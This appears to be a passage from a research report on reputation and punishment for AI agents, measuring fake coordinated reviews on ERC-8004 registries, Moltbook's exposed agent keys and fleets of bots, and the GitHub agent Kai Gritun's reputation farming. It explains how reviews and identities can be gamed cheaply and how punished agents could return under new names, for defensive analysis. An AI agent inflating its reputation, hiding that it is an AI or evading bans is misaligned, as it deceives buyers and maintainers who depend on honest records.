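| Target | Effect on copies that did nothing wrong | Easiest escape |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | None | Start another copy |
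| A configuration | Stops every copy with the same parts and instructions | Change a small part |
| A model | Stops agents of unrelated operators that use it | Switch to another model |
| The operator | May stop all its agents, including those it runs for honest customers | Use a new company or a hired credential |
| The model's developer | May raise prices or limit access for all its customers | Usually harder, because developers are few and well known |

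Whether a ban should cover every copy of an agent depends on why one copy misbehaved. Suppose an operator runs 100 identical agents and one sells junk data. If their shared instructions caused the problem, banning only that agent leaves 99 others likely to do the same. If an attacker corrupted that agent's memory, banning the configuration would stop 99 agents that work properly.

Outsiders often cannot tell which happened, but the operator usually can, which is a good reason to make the operator pay first. A financial penalty gives it an incentive to find the cause, and the market can leave the other 99 agents running while the operator investigates. If the operator runs agents for other people, it can pass the loss on to the customer whose instructions caused the harm.

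Banning a whole model is a much blunter penalty. Most of the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Hu and colleagues cite, rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so banning one family could remove a large part of the market because of one operator's instructions. But if agents from many unrelated operators use the same model and fail in the same way, the model is probably the cause, and its developer is best placed to correct it.

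## Measurements of open registries and networks of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and reviewing AI agents on blockchains. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to use it to give an agent a public identity without a credential, a deposit or an introduction. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured its use on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The researchers collected every registration and review from the launch until 13 May 2026, along with the files that owners had linked to their agents, transaction fees and traceable payments.

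### How agents register and receive reviews

To register an agent, its owner sends a transaction to the identity registry, a program that runs on the blockchain. The registry issues a token with the next free number, which becomes the agent's identity. The owner can link the token to a file that describes the agent and lists where to reach its services, or leave the link empty.

Owners can also transfer the token, and its reviews stay attached to the number, so the new owner gets a record somebody else earned. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents changed hands, most of them within a day and a half of the launch. But a transfer is not necessarily a sale. On Base, an account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

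A second registry holds the reviews. Each contains a number and up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". Reviewers don't have to register, put up a deposit or show that they bought anything. In an earlier draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, agents had to authorise each reviewer in advance, and scores had to be between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither restriction. According to the draft, Sybil attacks would still have been possible under its rules. Authorisation could also have helped dishonest sellers, who might have refused it to customers they planned to cheat.

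The registry stops an agent's owner, and anyone the owner has authorised to operate the agent, from reviewing it. But the registry checks only which address sent the review, not who controls that address, so an owner can get around the rule by using another wallet.

### Mostly empty registrations

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
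| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
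| Median fee for posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The study's abstract describes the declared services as live, but the researchers checked only that a valid file listed a service. The share of agents that actually work may be even lower.

Many agents never received a link, including 53% of those on Ethereum and 37% of those on Base. A missing link doesn't prove that a registration is an attack, because someone may reserve an identity before an agent is ready or register early in case the standard becomes popular. Liu found that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum were registered in under eight hours and belonged to 394 wallets.

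Wallet counts can mislead about how widely ownership of agents is spread, because one operator can use many wallets. The top 1% of wallets own only 12.1% of the agents on BNB Smart Chain, compared with 58.5% on Ethereum. But 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share the same description of a trading agent. One operator may be using a separate wallet for each of them, or thousands of people may be using a tool that fills in the same text, and the wallet counts are consistent with both explanations.

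The registries have kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August, and Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 by October. The speed of growth is uncertain because the counts use different methods. Jin and colleagues relied on a public summary that listed fewer agents on Base in August than the main study had found there in May.

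Other studies describe the same gap between registration and use. Jin and colleagues found that BNB Smart Chain had 62% of all identities but only 2% of reviews. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, found that a few wallets and reviewers accounted for much of the activity. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* describes many registered agents as inactive "zombies".

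### Reviewers with a common source of money

A new wallet normally needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees. The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first sent it money, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. If several reviewers' trails led to the same source, the researchers flagged the whole group. They combined trails across the three blockchains but ignored funding from smart contracts, programs that may serve many unrelated users.

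Most reviewed agents on Base and BNB Smart Chain had no reviews left after the flagged ones were removed. Before the removal, only about 5% of registered agents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain had any reviews, compared with 56% on Base.

A few groups of reviewers, each with a common funder, wrote many reviews. On BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the reviews on that blockchain. On Ethereum, a group of nine all rated the same three agents, more than three times each on average, and gave a score of 100 in 89% of their reviews.

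The researchers also found 80 wallets on Base that one operator had funded through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then sent no further transactions. Punishing the wallets later would be useless, since the operator had apparently finished with them. The main test excludes money from smart contracts, so it can miss groups like this one.

### What a flag can mean

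Two wallets with a common funder may belong to different people. An employer or a platform might send many people their first funds, and an exchange could pay thousands of customers from one ordinary wallet. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns. The evidence of common control is stronger for the largest groups, whose members also reuse the same scores and labels as they work through long lists of agents.

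The flags can be hard to interpret for reviews that cite a payment. The study flagged 713 of the 770 such reviews on Base. The researchers argue that citing a payment doesn't show a review is genuine, because the registry doesn't check the citation. But they also matched 669 Base reviews to real payments, nearly all to one marketplace's escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. At least 600 of the flagged reviews must therefore have cited a real payment.

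The reviewers might have paid agents run by their own operator, cited payments that somebody else had made, or been genuine customers whose wallets a common platform had funded. Researchers can't tell these apart because the escrow account hides which agent each payment was for.

Coordination can also be innocent. Liu found that a single automated account wrote 645 of the 980 reviews of the first 10,000 agents, and almost all of them were labelled as checks of trust or responsiveness. The account looks like a monitoring service. Its reviews are not necessarily false, but buyers shouldn't mistake them for the opinions of hundreds of customers.

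If the flagged reviewers were mainly there to praise particular agents, removing their reviews should lower scores. On Ethereum, scores fell by a median of 11 points among agents that still had other reviews, and by a median of 15.9 points for agents that declared a service. But on BNB Smart Chain, scores rose by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base the median change was only 0.2 points.

Reviewers on Base also rated 11,800 agents that had no link to a registration file, and 98.5% of those agents had flagged reviews. Customers probably could not have found agents with no description or listed service. Much of the reviewing on Base therefore looks like automated mass rating, with little attempt to promote particular sellers. The Ethereum results fit deliberate score inflation much better, but the score changes there come from only 164 agents.

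### The price of a better score

The registry can calculate a plain average of an agent's reviews, and it sets almost no limit on the numbers reviewers enter. If an agent has ten reviews averaging 60, a single review of 390 would raise the average to 90, because (600 + 390)/11 = 90. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, but one review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

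Capping scores at 100 would make this harder. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, the number of perfect scores needed to reach a target τ is

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ),

rounded up. The agent with ten reviews averaging 60 would need 30 perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost about 8 cents in fees on Base. But the median agent in the study's test needed only one. On each blockchain, between 68% and 88% of agents needed no more than five.

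A false rating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than it costs. The study compares the 0.27-cent fee on Base with the payments agents had received there. The median agent had received 70 cents, about 259 times the fee, and the mean was $16.74. These figures cover only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could reliably attribute to them, and do not include money that arrived through escrow.

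An agent's gain from a false rating would be the extra profit from customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, not its total takings. To cover the fee for one review, the median agent would need extra profit equal to about 0.4% of its takings.

In later payment data, Jin and colleagues found that automated payments on Base averaged 5.5 cents over 30 days in July and early August. A seller of junk data has almost no production costs, so one extra sale at that price would pay for about 20 reviews on Base. On Ethereum, one review costs as much as that sale would bring in, so a seller there would need more victims or larger orders.

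The possible gains from faking a reputation are also small. The 84,314 sellers in the same data took in an average of about $7.60 each over the 30 days, so to earn much, an operator would have to automate the fraud across many agents or find customers who spend far more than average.

Nobody has shown that buyers act on these scores. The study did not measure whether a higher score brought an agent more sales, and it found that at most 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made a payment of the kind agents use. If buyers ignore the registry's average, posting a false rating costs little but has no benefit.

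When buyers do rely on the average, cheap reviews also weaken the punishment of sellers by making it cheaper for them to start over. If one fake review can give Agent 87 a perfect average, its principal can replace the score it lost with Agent 41 for less than a cent on Base.

The study recommends that the registry require and check proof that reviewers paid the agent, limit the combined influence of reviewers with a common funder, and require larger stakes for more influential reviews. These changes would make fake reviews more expensive, but the limit on common funders could also reduce the influence of honest customers who got their first funds from the same platform.

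### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and earn "karma", a public score. In early 2026 it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security firm Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database (*Hacking Moltbook*). The database listed only about 17,000 owners, or an average of 88 agents per owner.

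Moltbook did not limit how quickly people could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. It also had no way to check that an AI was behind an account, so people could pose as agents and post. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots", according to Fortune (2026).

The ownership figures show that some people registered many agents, but the distribution could be very uneven. If one owner had registered a million agents, the others would average only about 29 each. The figures also don't show how many posts people wrote themselves, since somebody with 88 agents might have left them all to run unattended. On a site that allows it, owning many agents is not an attack. It becomes a Sybil attack if the owner uses them to raise one another's karma or to make an opinion look popular, and the ownership count cannot show how often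 that happened.

The database also exposed the secret keys that agents used to log in, including those of accounts with the most karma. Anyone who copied a key could post as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that weaknesses like these allow impersonation on a large scale. They also make punishment unreliable, because an owner could be banned or lose karma for what someone else did after taking over the account. Moltbook's maintainer fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's first message.

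### A contributor called Kai Gritun

An agent can also build a record quickly under a single name. Kai Gritun is an AI agent with an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share and collaborate on code. According to Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a report for the security company Socket, the agent proposed 103 code changes to 95 projects within two weeks of the account's creation. Maintainers accepted several, including changes to the major projects Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn.

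The GitHub profile did not identify Kai Gritun as an AI, but the agent disclosed this when it emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the PouchDB database. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent offered to contribute and mentioned at least six accepted changes to another project. Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that agents doing this could help set up attacks on important software.

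The warning is reasonable, but a list of accepted changes doesn't show what the agent's principal intends. An honest newcomer eager to help might produce the same list. The record also shows no sign of whitewashing or a Sybil attack, since it covers one account under one name.

Newcomers to Godot earn trust through useful work such as bug fixes. Kai Gritun had changes accepted within two weeks, which suggests that requiring such work adds little to the effort of starting over under another name when a principal's agents can do the work again.

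### Punished agents that return

None of these studies followed agents after a punishment to see whether they came back. The ERC-8004 study documented large numbers of identities and reviewers. The 79 abandoned wallets on Base show that some operators discard identities after use, but there is no sign that anyone had punished those wallets. Moltbook's ownership figures come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether any owner had replaced a banned agent.

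Cheats also face little punishment under ERC-8004. Customers can leave bad reviews, but the standard has no procedure for banning an agent. If buyers ignore the reviews, a dishonest seller can keep its old name. In that case, we couldn't use a low number of cheats returning under new names to judge whether punishment works, because there would be hardly any punishment.

Among people, the sellers in Wibral's laboratory market who repeatedly cheated and erased their ratings provide direct evidence, but the experiment had no bans.

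*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* tested a scoring system for researchers in a simulation. The original system ranked an inactive newcomer above 89% of accounts because it filled in the newcomer's missing data badly, while a strong, established researcher ranked above only 75%. Even after the designers corrected the system, 23% of honest accounts would have ranked higher with a fresh identity. The designers concluded that the rules for admitting newcomers, not the scoring formula, determine whether the cost of an identity deters whitewashing.

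The simulation measures the motive to return under a new identity but not how often owners act on it. To measure that, researchers could find agents that lost most of their sales after bad reviews, then check whether the same source soon funded another agent. They would need to compare these owners with similar owners whose agents had kept their customers, because many people register several agents anyway. If 30% of the punished owners registered another agent within a month and 28% of the others did, there would be little sign of whitewashing. The test would miss cheats who paid for their new agent from an unconnected wallet.
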